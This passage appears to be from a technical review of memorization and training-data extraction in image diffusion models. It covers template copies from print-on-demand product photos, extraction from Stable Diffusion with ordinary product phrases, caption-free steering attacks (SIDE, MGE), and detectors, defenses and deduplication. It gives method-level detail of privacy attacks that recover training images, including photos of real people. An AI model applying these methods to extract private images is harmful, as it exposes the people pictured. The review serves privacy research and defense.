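The experiments used small datasets and pretrained models, so the size of the effect may differ in a model trained from scratch. But the result is consistent with the low yield of the 2023 attack. It also means that the number of copies is a poor guide to which duplicates to remove first, since 50 copies with one caption may carry more risk than 300 copies with different captions.

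### How developers deduplicate now

Dataset builders now commonly do more than check for identical URLs and captions, the method Carlini and colleagues criticized. They usually start with exact file matching, but this removes only a small part of the duplication. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that it removed 3 to 5 percent of a typical web collection, and that perceptual hashing removed about 8 percent more. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar first step, followed by comparing image embeddings.

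Perceptual hashing works poorly on template images, and some developers have switched to SSCD. *MONET* (2026) found that perceptual hashes became unreliable when one image was a flipped or cropped version of another or had a different background, while SSCD scores stayed high for such pairs. It removed images with a similarity of at least 0.75 and kept pairs below that because they usually showed related but different scenes. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also used SSCD, partly to reduce memorization, and removed about 20 percent of its images.

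A lower similarity threshold catches more templates but also discards more distinct pictures. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of images with permissive licenses, used a cautious rule because such images are expensive to collect. It removed one image from a pair only if their similarity was above 0.9625. A stricter rule applied to connected groups of at least five near-copies, from which it kept a single image. The stricter rule is well suited to reducing memorization because it targets the images that repeat most, but it could also remove most of a series of product photos if each resembles the next closely enough.

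A few projects look for templates specifically. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes several rounds of deduplication for an image-editing model, the last of which removes "templates with minimal variation". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) studies scanned documents, where two copies of a printed form may differ only in what people wrote on them. Perceptual hashing greatly undercounts such pairs, so the researchers instead took the ten training documents most similar to each test document and matched small visual details between them. The shared printing revealed the template even when the handwriting differed. The same approach could find a room that appears with 200 carpets, though matching details takes far more computation per pair than comparing two fingerprints.

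## Template images from everyday prompts

Carlini et al. and Webster used training captions as prompts, many of them long and specific, while Yarkoni and colleagues used short, ordinary product phrases. For example, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" could make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce part of a shop photograph, including the real person who modeled the shirt. *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* (Yarkoni and Livni, 2025) described the first version of this attack. An extended version, with Mahmood Sharif as a third author, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

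### Where template images come from

A print-on-demand shop makes a T-shirt only after someone orders it, so it has no finished shirt to photograph. Its software takes an existing photograph, such as one of a person in a plain shirt, and blends each design into the area of the shirt. If the shop sells 5,000 designs, it gets 5,000 product pictures from one photograph, and other websites may show the same pictures. Each picture has the form

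xᵢ = (1 − m) · b + m · dᵢ

where b is the original photograph, dᵢ is design number i, and the mask m is 1 on the printed area and 0 everywhere else. Each picture xᵢ may have a duplicate count of 1, but the background b appears in all of them.

The captions vary in the same way. One listing on the shopping site Society6 is titled "Dear Clementine- Oranges on white Wall Mural". The design's name changes between listings, but "Wall Mural" keeps appearing with the same few rooms. The model can therefore learn to reproduce the background when given the product phrase, much as it can learn to reproduce a whole picture from a repeated caption.

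Webster, who first described template images, had already suspected that they came from online shops. Yarkoni and colleagues checked this against published data on duplicates in LAION. The data included pictures from print-on-demand shops, but the duplicate search had missed many variants of the same picture.

The researchers also created templates on purpose. They photographed a coffee mug beside a phone in three positions, covered part of each photo with simple patterns, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. The model then reproduced the backgrounds exactly. When they repeated the experiment with realistic product pictures, the model blended or altered the backgrounds instead of copying them exactly. The experiment supports the explanation, though a model memorizes much more easily when trained on a handful of templates than on LAION.

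### Finding the phrases and the copies

To get product phrases without accessing the training set, the researchers asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand websites that appear in LAION-5B. They then collected product categories from March 2021 archives of those sites, because the last web crawl in LAION-5B dates from April 2021. This gave them around 108 phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts" and "athletic shoes".

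For comparison with earlier attacks, they also took phrases from captions that others had already found to be memorized. For example, they shortened "Outshak Hand-Knotted Beige/Blue Area Rug by Shalom Brothers" to "Area Rug".

They added one of six patterns to each phrase: "Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" or "red". The pattern changes the print on the product, so a background that repeats across several patterns is easy to notice. They generated 25 to 50 images for each prompt.

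The search for repeated backgrounds starts by masking out the product, which should vary between images. Because the phrase names the product, a ready-made segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to an object, can find the shirt or rug. CLIP then turns the rest of each image into an embedding, and the program links two images if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95. Any clique of two or more images counts as a suspected template.

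This rule is loose enough that one clique included slightly zoomed versions of the same curtain picture. It also matches some images by coincidence, since two shirts on plain white backgrounds look alike once the shirts are removed. The researchers therefore checked the cliques by eye and also looked for copies the program had missed because of the segmentation models.

Finally, they looked for the original photographs with Google Lens, a visual search tool, and on the shops' category pages. In doing so, they also found some copies that the model had produced only once.

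The whole attack ran on a single GPU, so it mainly requires human labor. It needs no training images or captions, but an attacker must have a rough idea of which websites the training set covers and when they were crawled. Finding the original on a shop's website is also less direct proof than finding it in the training data, though the researchers found a matching image and caption in LAION for some of the copies.

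### What the phrases produced

The main experiment used about 11,400 generated images. Running all 108 phrases with all six patterns and at least 25 images each would take at least 16,200, so the experiment cannot have covered every combination. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one copied template, and Yarkoni and colleagues identified 67 different templates. The products included rugs, pillows, phone cases, shower curtains and luggage.

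The most troubling copies show real people. Prompts such as "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" and "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" produced images of models whose photographs the researchers found on the shopping sites Redbubble and Zazzle. A magazine article had already named one of the models.

In the 2023 attack, the prompt that produced Anne Graham Lotz's portrait contained her name, but the T-shirt prompts mention only a garment, so a user could easily assume the model had invented the person. Stable Diffusion often distorts faces, but someone may still be recognizable from a tattoo, haircut or pose.

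Some outputs mix or alter their sources. In one T-shirt picture, the tattoo came from one photograph and the hair from another. In a group of pictures with the same wall tapestry scene, the plant on the right changed slightly from image to image. A background from T-shirt pictures also appeared behind a tank top.

The researchers call this last effect leakage. However, shops sometimes use one photograph for several products, so an apparent leak may be a faithful copy. The mug experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled the training images. When they prompted the fine-tuned model for a tea cup, it produced backgrounds similar to those in the mug photographs.

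Deciding whether blends like these count as copies is partly a matter of judgment, so the researchers tested their own labels in a user study. They used personal networks to recruit 70 volunteers without special expertise. For each question, participants saw a source photograph and two generated images, and chose which of the two had elements copied from the source. They could also answer "both" or "none".

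Each person answered 18 or 19 questions about the 56 source photographs, so an average of about 23 people judged each photograph. Their answers supported the researchers' labels. The comparison image came from the same prompt with a different seed, which is a good control because both images should show the same kind of product. However, the researchers selected the examples and told participants to look for copying. The study confirms that people can see the similarities in these cases, but it did not test all 67 templates.

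### Prompts that people had typed

Yarkoni and colleagues then searched two public collections of real prompts for the phrases they had identified, to see whether people use them when generating images.

| Collection | Prompts searched | Prompts with a phrase | Prompts tested | Prompts that produced a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney prompts | 7.13 million | 12,706 | 20 | 8 |
| DiffusionDB (Stable Diffusion prompts) | 1.8 million | 818 | 15 | 7 |

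The Midjourney links had expired and DiffusionDB was too large, so they couldn't examine the users' original images. They chose 35 short prompts and generated new images from them. One prompt was "Walter White Wall Mural", presumably a request for the character from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the setting from the Society6 listing for the mural of oranges.

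Fifteen of the 35 prompts (43 percent) produced at least one template. This rate overstates the risk to a typical user. The researchers chose short prompts, in which the product phrase probably has more influence, and generated dozens of images per prompt, while a user may stop after a few.

Even if the rate held for every prompt containing one of the phrases, it would affect only about 1 in 1,300 Midjourney prompts and 1 in 5,100 DiffusionDB prompts. But other phrases may also produce templates, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. It does show that a person can get a copied photograph without trying to, which the 2023 attack did not test.

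### What a clique of ten leaves out

The 2023 filter can miss template copies no matter how often they appear, because changing the print on the shirt makes the tiled distance between two images large. Yarkoni and colleagues avoid this by masking the product before they compare images.

The filter also misses some phrases that lead to several templates, because it requires at least 10 matching images out of 500. Suppose 6 percent of the outputs for a phrase are template copies, or about 30 images in a batch of 500, and all copies of the same template link to one another. If the copies all share one background, the filter almost certainly flags the phrase. If they are spread evenly over six backgrounds, each background appears about five times, and the chance that any of them reaches ten is only about 17 percent.

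This situation seems common. Yarkoni and colleagues describe "template groups", in which several phrases lead to several backgrounds. For example, "Throw Pillow", "Decorative Cushion" and "Pillow Sham" belong to one group.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They generated 20 images for each of 500 prompts from Webster's list and matched every copy to the most similar of 498 training images. The outputs of a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images. The true variety may be smaller, because Webster's list includes a series of carpet advertisements, and several of the matched images could show the same room with different carpets.

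Lowering the minimum alone would not solve the problem, because the tiled distance would still separate many template copies, and coincidental matches would become more common.

If this filter finds few images, that is weak evidence that the model rarely reproduces training material, though none of this casts doubt on the 107 images extracted in 2023.

### Comparing the counts

Yarkoni and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones in a table, but the numbers in different rows measure different things. The version below adds a description of what each number covers.

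| Study | Prompts tried on Stable Diffusion v1 | Images generated in the search | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 random captions | 9,000 | about 170 | Generated images with an SSCD score above 0.5 against 12 million training images |
| Carlini and colleagues | 350,000 captions | 175 million | 107 | Training images copied across the whole frame |
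| Webster | 2 million captions | 120,000 one-step images, after a first pass with the white-box score | 153 | Exact, template and retrieved copies together |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 phrases with added patterns | about 11,400 | 67 | Different templates, confirmed by eye |

The phrase attack found one template for every 170 images, while the 2023 attack found one training image for every 1.6 million. This nearly 10,000-fold difference does not measure how much better the newer attack is, because a template may match only the background of a photograph, and the researchers did not use a distance threshold to decide which templates counted. They also chose phrases from shops that they expected the model to have memorized.

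The closest comparison is with the 45 template copies among Webster's 153. Webster's test was stricter because it required a close pixel match outside the mask with an image in LAION, but Yarkoni and colleagues found a similar number of templates without using the training captions.

### Models from 2024

Yarkoni and colleagues also tested other models with phrases that had worked on v1.4. DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, which are about as old as v1.4, both reproduced templates. Three newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, did so to a lesser extent. Midjourney v6.1's copies usually differed from the source in some details. The phrase "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", which had produced nearly exact copies before, still produced pictures that closely resembled the source.

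The evidence for the three newer models is weak because it consists of selected examples instead of a count over a fixed set of prompts. The example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 that the researchers discuss most is also not a clear copy. They prompted the model with the long Amazon description of a round beach towel, changing only the pattern. The outputs were distorted but showed a person in a recognizable pose, which they matched to a template they already knew from v1.4.

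A model could produce a person posing with a beach towel without having memorized that photograph. The evidence of memorization would be more convincing if people who did not know the expected template could pick it out from a set of similar photographs. The prompt was also nothing like the short, everyday phrases that made the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4 notable.

Di and colleagues generated 2,500 images with Stable Diffusion 3 from Webster's 500 prompts and saw no significant memorization. But those prompts came from a search on Stable Diffusion v1, and the researchers acknowledge that different versions may have memorized different images.

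The same problem affects the phrases that Yarkoni and colleagues reused from v1.4. They found that DeepFloyd produced some templates that v1.4 had not, so testing a model only with v1.4's phrases can miss other templates it has memorized.

Researchers have few confirmed examples of memorization to test newer models with. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that verified sets of memorized prompts and images are still limited for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, so the researchers had to create the memorization by fine-tuning SDXL on 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs. Newer models may memorize fewer templates than v1.4, or they may memorize different ones that nobody has searched for.

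### An existing detector and defense

Yarkoni and colleagues also tested a detector for partial copies, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*. The detector uses the cross-attention between image patches and prompt tokens. In the last denoising step, patches normally give almost no weight to the token that marks the end of the text. Patches that copy a training image give it much more weight, a pattern Chen and colleagues call a "bright ending".

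The detector uses these attention weights as a mask m. Within the mask, it measures how much the prompt changes the predicted noise:

LD = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖(f(xₜ, p) − f(xₜ, ∅)) ∘ m‖ / mean(m)

Here f(xₜ, p) is the noise the network predicts with prompt p, f(xₜ, ∅) is its prediction with an empty prompt, T is the number of denoising steps used, and ∘ multiplies two arrays element by element. A high score suggests memorization.

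Chen and colleagues tested the detector on v1.4 with memorized prompts from Webster's list. For partial copies, it reached an AUC of 0.943 after one step and 0.996 over all 50 steps. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen non-copy.

The detector did much worse on images from product phrases. Yarkoni and colleagues added "Abstract Art" to each phrase, generated images from three seeds and labeled them by hand. At the default threshold, the detector's accuracy was 0.595. It caught 72 percent of the copies, and 52 percent of the images it flagged were copies.

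These figures imply that about 43 percent of the test images were copies, so a program that always answered "no copy" would have been right about 57 percent of the time, nearly as often as the detector. The detector also flagged about half of the images that were not copies.

The results differ partly because the two teams tested differently. Most of the non-copies in the original test came from unrelated prompts, while here they came from the same product phrases as the copies, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Also, accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC doesn't, so a threshold chosen for product phrases might have given better accuracy than the default.

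The accompanying defense, called PRSS, comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*. It starts only when the detector flags a prompt. A language model then writes up to 25 alternatives with a similar meaning, and the program takes the first one that scores below the threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. Generation then moves away from the original prompt p and toward the alternative p′:

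predicted noise = f(xₜ, p) + s · (f(xₜ, p′) − f(xₜ, p))

The number s, which is greater than 1, sets the strength of the push. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" became "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast", and the model stopped reproducing the training image.

Yarkoni and colleagues applied PRSS to the 43 productive phrases, using three seeds for each. The number of phrases that produced a template fell from 28 without PRSS to 22 with it, though some of this drop could be chance because there were so few seeds. Some of the rewritten prompts also no longer produced the requested product.

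Rewriting the prompt may work better for the podcast than for the T-shirt because it can remove the words in the podcast's title that are linked to the memorized picture. A rewritten T-shirt prompt still has to mention a T-shirt or something close to it, and related phrases often produce the same backgrounds.

Other defenses also work less well on templates than on exact copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) compares six of them on v1.4. Without a defense, the average SSCD similarity to the training image was 0.875 for exact copies and 0.776 for templates. With the defenses, it fell to between 0.206 and 0.526 for exact copies, but only to between 0.655 and 0.699 for templates.

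Di and colleagues saw a similar pattern with methods that change the model's weights. Most of these methods removed over 90 percent of the exact copies, but many images still had a foreground copied from the training data.

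## Extraction without captions

Yarkoni and colleagues replaced training captions with everyday phrases. Unconditional models take no text, so an attacker has no obvious way to direct one toward a memorized image. Carlini and colleagues found memorized images in such models by generating a very large number of samples and searching the training set for matches. Later researchers tried to steer the model toward its training images during generation.

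### A million pictures from 16 small models

Carlini and colleagues trained 16 unconditional diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the dataset's 50,000 images. They generated 65,536 images from each model, 1,048,576 in total, and looked for copies of training images among them.

With Stable Diffusion, each prompt came with a known training image, so the researchers could confirm a match by measuring the distance between that image and the generated one. Without captions, a generated image could match any image in the dataset. A fixed ℓ2 threshold no longer worked, because even at 0.05, almost all the images that passed were plain skies and landscapes. The researchers also tried CLIP embeddings and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, but neither identified copies reliably.

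They settled on a relative distance, which compares the nearest training image with the next nearest ones:

ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ2(x̂, x) / (α · (1/n) · Σ ℓ2(x̂, y)), summed over the n training images y nearest to x̂

Here x̂ is the generated picture and x is a training image. They used n = 50 and α = 0.5, so a value of 1 means that x is half as far from x̂ as the 50 nearest training images are on average. The nearest image can't be farther away than that average, so its value never exceeds 2.

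In the paper's example, one generated image was only 0.06 away from a training image but did not count as a copy, because it showed a blue sky and many other training images of skies were about as close. Another was 0.07 away from its nearest training image and did count, because almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. If the average distance to the 50 nearest training images is 0.07 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the relative distances are about 1.7 and 0.7.

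With this test, the researchers found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 percent of CIFAR-10. After they removed near-duplicates and retrained, they found 986. Equally reasonable settings, with α between 0.3 and 0.7 and n between 10 and 100, gave counts within 30 percent of 1,280, or between about 900 and 1,660.

The relative distance does not detect reproductions of heavily duplicated images. If an image has 50 copies in the training set, a perfect reproduction is equally close to all 50, so its relative distance is 2, the same as for an image with no match. This matters little on CIFAR-10, but most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies.

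Carlini and colleagues write that this procedure "is not a realistic attack" and present it as a check that small models can memorize. Generating the images requires only black-box access, but finding the copies requires the whole training set, and anyone who has that already has the images. They are less cautious when they use the same procedure to compare diffusion models with GANs, calling it a practical black-box attack that could seemingly apply to any unconditional model. An outsider would still need another way to recognize the copies.

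The total also combines images from 16 models, whereas a single ready-made model yielded 301 or 232 images from the same number of samples. Pooling probably helps because different models memorize partly different images, and because each of the 16 was trained on only 25,000 images.

Some images seem easier to memorize than others, whatever the model. A GAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 training images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280. If the models had memorized images at random, the overlap would have been about 10. Both lists came from the same distance test, so any bias in the test toward certain images would increase the overlap, but hardly by a factor of 24.

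### Why a label might help

An unconditional model trained on 50,000 pictures spreads its output over all of them, while a label narrows the range. Gu and colleagues found that random labels turned a CIFAR-10 model with no detectable copying into one that mostly copied. They also varied the number of labels, using 5,000 training images. When every image had the same label, which is equivalent to having no labels, about 10 percent of outputs were copies. With 1,000 random labels, or about five images per label, more than 90 percent were copies.

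They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs. When every caption was "a picture", 22 percent of the outputs were copies, compared with 47 percent when the captions also named the type of object.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, try to get the same benefit from a model that had no labels in training. (They are a different team from the one behind the bright-ending detector.) Their method, surrogate conditional data extraction, makes labels from the model's own output:

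1. Generate a large set of pictures from the target model.
2. Turn each picture into an embedding, using SSCD in the main experiments, and sort the embeddings into 100 clusters.
3. Discard loose clusters, whose members have an average cosine similarity below 0.5 to the cluster's center.
4. Train a classifier to recognize which cluster a picture belongs to, even when the picture is noisy.
5. Generate new pictures, choosing a cluster at random each time and using the classifier to steer toward it.

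The steering changes the predicted noise at every step. In the notation used for the denoising network above, the guided prediction is

f(xₜ, t) − λ · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

where p(c | xₜ) is the classifier's probability that the noisy picture xₜ belongs to cluster c, and the gradient ∇ is the change to the picture that raises this probability fastest. The number λ sets the strength.

For Stable Diffusion, training such a classifier would take too much computation, so Chen and colleagues instead use LoRA to fine-tune the model on images it generated and their cluster labels. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both versions require white-box access. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* states that its own search does not use a feature extractor, clustering or extra training.

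### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They place a narrow Gaussian around each training image, call the combined distribution q, and measure memorization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p), which is small when the model's output distribution p fits q well. Suppose a label picks out a subset of the data with distribution pᵢ, and a model conditioned on that label matches pᵢ exactly. As the Gaussians shrink and the subset grows without limit,

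divergence with the label − divergence without it → −KL(pᵢ ‖ p) ≤ 0

The labeled model therefore fits the subset's images at least as well as the unlabeled one does.

This is correct but has little bearing on copying. A model that generates only cats fits a collection of cat photographs better than one that generates everything, even if every cat it generates is new. The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of the subset, and such a model would have no particular tendency to reproduce its training images.

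The theorem also cannot explain Gu and colleagues' result with random labels, though Chen and colleagues offer it as an explanation. Random labels split the data into subsets with the same distribution as the whole, so pᵢ equals p, the divergence between them is zero, and the theorem predicts no benefit. Gu and colleagues found a very large one. A better explanation is that when only a few pictures share a label, the network has fewer candidates to average over.

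Gu and colleagues' models also had labels throughout training, so the labels could cause memorization. SIDE adds its classifier after training and doesn't change the model's weights, so the classifier can only direct the model to images it has already memorized.

Dividing the output into clusters does not achieve this on its own. If the classifier were perfect, λ were 1, and each cluster came up as often as it does in ordinary sampling, the steered pictures would have the same overall distribution as unsteered ones. Any gain has to come from departing from these conditions, such as by choosing small clusters as often as large ones, discarding loose clusters, or steering harder than λ = 1. The preprint *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested steering strength with 50,000 pictures at each whole-number value of λ from 0 to 50. The memorization score rose at first and then fell, because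 very strong steering distorted the pictures.

### How many images SIDE recovered

Chen and colleagues tested six training sets, three of them from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained most of the models themselves, for up to 3,000 passes through the data, but used the released Stable Diffusion 1.5 for LAION-5B.

The SIDE paper compares its method with plain sampling and with steering by a classifier that wasn't trained on noisy images. It labels both baselines "Carlini", although Carlini et al.'s 2023 CIFAR-10 experiment used no steering and their attack on Stable Diffusion used captions. The paper's claim to outperform attacks on conditional models therefore doesn't extend to attacks that use training captions as prompts.

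They report percentages in three bands of similarity. The table converts the strictest band to approximate numbers of different training images.

| Training data | Pictures generated | Plain sampling | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 42 | 64 | 76 |
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 51,200 | 20 | 42 | 76 |
| CelebA-25000 | 50,000 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| CelebA | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
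| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LAION-5B | 512,000 | 0 | 15 | 31 |

SIDE has the highest count in every row, but two of its six results rest on a single image. The paper's most prominent figure is that 20.5 percent of SIDE's pictures matched a training image from CelebA-25000, against 8.7 percent with the ordinary classifier. Those matches fall in the loosest band, with SSCD scores of 0.4 to 0.5, and Somepalli and colleagues had warned that even a score above 0.5 doesn't confirm a copy. Only 0.03 percent of the pictures scored above 0.6.

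For LAION-5B, the researchers checked the pictures only against images that others had already found to be memorized. The 31 matches show that SIDE can extract some of these known images without their captions, but not whether it can discover new ones.

On LAION-5B, using more than 400 clusters raised the number of different training images recovered but slightly lowered the share of generated images that matched any training image. The choice of embedding network made little difference.

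The preprint also describes a black-box version, which requires a model that accepts text. It evolves a population of 50 prompts and keeps those whose images best fit a target cluster. After 40,000 queries to a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, the rate of distinct images in the strictest band was 0.010 percent, or about four images if that percentage is a share of all queries. Chen and colleagues describe the cost as extreme and the success rate as low.

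In another variant, the attacker plants target images in someone else's fine-tuning data, each captioned with a random string, and later uses the strings as prompts. The attacker must already have the images to plant them, so this would not count as extraction under the 2023 definition.

### Steering by a membership score

SIDE steers toward clusters in the hope that they contain memorized images. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, steer toward membership in the training set itself. Their method, membership-guided extraction, starts from an existing membership inference test:

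R(x) = ‖ f(x, 0) − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · f(x, 0), t) ‖

The test asks the network what noise it predicts in a clean picture x, mixes that same noise into the picture at the strength of step t, and measures how far the network's new prediction is from the noise just added. Training images tend to give a small error R. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so Mei and colleagues replace it with a smooth probability:

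p(x in training set) ≈ sigmoid(−(R(x) − τ) / φ)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, τ is the cutoff between members and non-members, and a small φ makes the transition sharp.

During generation there is no finished picture to test, only a noisy one. The method therefore uses the network's one-step estimate of the clean picture, x̂₀, and the guided noise prediction becomes

f(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log sigmoid(−(R(x̂₀) − τ) / φ)

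This is SIDE's formula with the membership probability in place of the cluster probability. The strength s is 70 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. The method needs no separate classifier because the target model supplies the score.

Optimizing a score can exploit its weaknesses. Mei and colleagues found that steering often produced pictures that scored as members but had poor detail and matched nothing in the training set. They reduced the problem by altering the estimate x̂₀ in four ways (changing its colors, resizing it, shifting it and cutting out a patch) and averaging the four gradients. A picture that scores well only because of a precise arrangement of pixels should lose its advantage after such changes, while a real copy should mostly keep it. With all four alterations, the method extracted 141 CIFAR-10 images. Without any, it extracted 18, fewer than plain sampling did.

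The method also saves time by steering at only 12 of the 100 denoising steps, in the middle of the process, when the picture has a rough shape but little detail. To save more time, it runs the first half of denoising once for every four pictures, then splits into four branches with different noise.

### What MGE recovered

Mei and colleagues compare MGE with plain generation using two sampling procedures. DDPM takes many steps and adds fresh noise at each one, while DDIM takes fewer and, in this baseline, adds no noise. ADM and EDM are diffusion model designs. Each count is the number of different training images recovered from 250,000 generated pictures for Stable Diffusion and 131,072 for each of the other models.

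| Model and training data | Plain, DDPM | Plain, DDIM | MGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, CIFAR-10 | 55 | 26 | 141 |
| ADM, CIFAR-100 | 129 | 52 | 358 |
| ADM, Tiny-ImageNet | 41 | 24 | 163 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 17 | 46 |
| EDM, AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 17 | 27 | 123 |
| EDM, FFHQ (human faces) | 4 | 2 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, LAION | 7 | 5 | 27 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline of 55 images looks fair. Carlini and colleagues had recovered 301 images from a single OpenAI model with eight times as many samples. The baseline is more than an eighth of that, as expected, because later samples produce more repeats and fewer new images.

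Mei and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 500 most duplicated images in LAION-2B, generated 500 pictures for each, and used the membership score as well as the caption to steer the model. The test shows that a white-box attacker who has the captions can recover about four times as many images with this steering. Because every prompt was a caption, this isn't extraction without captions, and it doesn't show that the score could replace them.

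The plain DDPM result also helps with the earlier comparison between Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Imagen reproduced 2.3 percent of its 1,000 most duplicated images, but Carlini and colleagues did not report the corresponding figure for Stable Diffusion. In the plain DDPM test, Stable Diffusion reproduced 7 of 500 images, or 1.4 percent. The model version and duplicate ranking differ from those of 2023, but the gap between 1.4 and 2.3 percent could be due to chance and is far smaller than the 75-fold difference between the two published rates.

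The main MGE results all require white-box access, because computing the gradient means working backward through the network. A variant estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the picture and measuring the effect on the score. It recovered 118 of the 141 images at a little over half the speed. As Mei and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker would still have to feed noisy pictures into the network and read its noise predictions, which an ordinary image service doesn't allow.

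### How much depends on the settings

The figure of 141 comes from one particular combination of settings, and small changes to it cost about half the images.

| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Images extracted |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 141 |
| Guidance strength 60 or 80 instead of 70 | 70 or 58 |
| Two or eight branches instead of four | 60 or 65 |
| One or two alterations instead of four | 58 or 57 |
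| 1/φ of 10 instead of 15 | 54 |
| Steering spread over the whole process | 47 |
| No steering, same sampler | 6 |

Most nearby settings yield only slightly more than the 55 images from plain DDPM sampling. An attacker would have trouble finding the peak, because counting the extracted images requires the training set. The run with 141 images may also have been lucky. Three runs on CIFAR-100 with different seeds gave 346, 351 and 358 images, which is evidence against luck, but Mei and colleagues report no repeat runs for CIFAR-10.

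The other datasets are better evidence that the gain is real. With the same settings, MGE recovered about three times as many images as DDPM on CIFAR-100 and four times as many on Tiny-ImageNet.

The last row of the table isolates the effect of steering. With the same sampler and branches but no guidance, the count falls from 141 to 6, so guidance by the membership score raises the count more than 20-fold. But an attacker without guidance would not choose that sampler, and the gain over the best plain alternative is 2.6-fold.

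The results got worse when Mei and colleagues steered generation more precisely by replacing the one-step estimate with a multistep one. The model kept generating the same few training images. Repeats rose from about 1,100 to almost 14,000, and only 15 to 18 different images remained. A strong membership signal seems to lead to the images the model has memorized best, which is useful for confirming a leak but less useful for measuring its extent.

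### Equal compute and equal definitions

The counts for MGE and plain sampling come from equal numbers of generated pictures, but the methods took different amounts of time to generate them. Mei and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10, MGE recovered 0.78 different images per minute on one GPU, compared with 0.37 for DDIM and 0.08 for DDPM. The MGE run therefore took about 2.6 times as long as the DDIM run. Given as much time as MGE, DDIM could have recovered at most about 67 images, so MGE's lead at equal compute is roughly twofold. The DDPM run took almost four times as long as the MGE run.

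The timings for Stable Diffusion are less believable. Extracting five images at 0.033 per minute would take about two and a half hours. DDIM would have had to generate 250,000 images in that time, or 27 per second, which is much too fast for that model on a single GPU.

Chen and colleagues match SIDE and plain sampling only on the number of pictures in the final stage. They don't count the training of SIDE's classifier or the pictures SIDE generates for clustering, so plain sampling gets less compute than SIDE.

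The definition of a copy varies even more than the compute. The next table gives, for each test, the largest distance at which the nearest training image still counts as a match. Chen and colleagues cite the 2023 settings for the relative distance without listing them, so the table assumes they kept those settings.

| Test | Cutoff | Nearest training image must be closer than |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9 | 45% of the average distance to the 50 nearest |
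| Mei and colleagues, AFHQv2 and FFHQ | 1.3 | 65% of that average |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strictest band | 1.4 | 70% of that average |
| Gu and colleagues | 1/3 | 33% of the distance to the second nearest |

Chen and colleagues' strictest band runs from 1.35 to 1.4. That range would exclude exact copies, whose relative distance is close to zero, so Chen and colleagues presumably count everything below 1.4. Even then, the band includes pictures that Mei and colleagues would reject. Mei and colleagues also checked their candidates by eye. They loosened the cutoff for AFHQv2 and FFHQ because hardly any pictures passed a stricter one, so the 123 and 23 images in those rows are weaker matches than the 141 from CIFAR-10.

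The rule that Gu and colleagues used was still in use in 2026, when *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* applied it to small face pictures. The rule fails when a training image has even one duplicate, because a generated copy is then equally close to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. This may partly explain why Gu and colleagues found no copies in 10,000 pictures from an unconditional CIFAR-10 model. At the 2023 rate for single models, they could have expected two or three.

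Mei and colleagues reran SIDE on CIFAR-10 under their own definition. SIDE recovered 96 images, or 0.073 percent of the number of pictures generated, about a tenth of the 0.76 percent that Chen and colleagues had reported. The rate for plain sampling was also a tenth of the original, 0.042 percent instead of 0.42. The original experiment's looser definition, smaller number of pictures and different model probably all inflated its rates, but they inflated both about equally. SIDE's rate was 1.8 times that of plain sampling in the original experiment and 1.7 times in the rerun.

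Steering therefore seems to improve the yield by a factor of two or three under the same definition. It doesn't remove the need for the training set, which both teams used to pick out the copies. Without the training set, ranking MGE's pictures by membership score would do little to identify the real copies, because MGE pushes every picture toward a high score.

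## Repeated noising and denoising as a search for stored images

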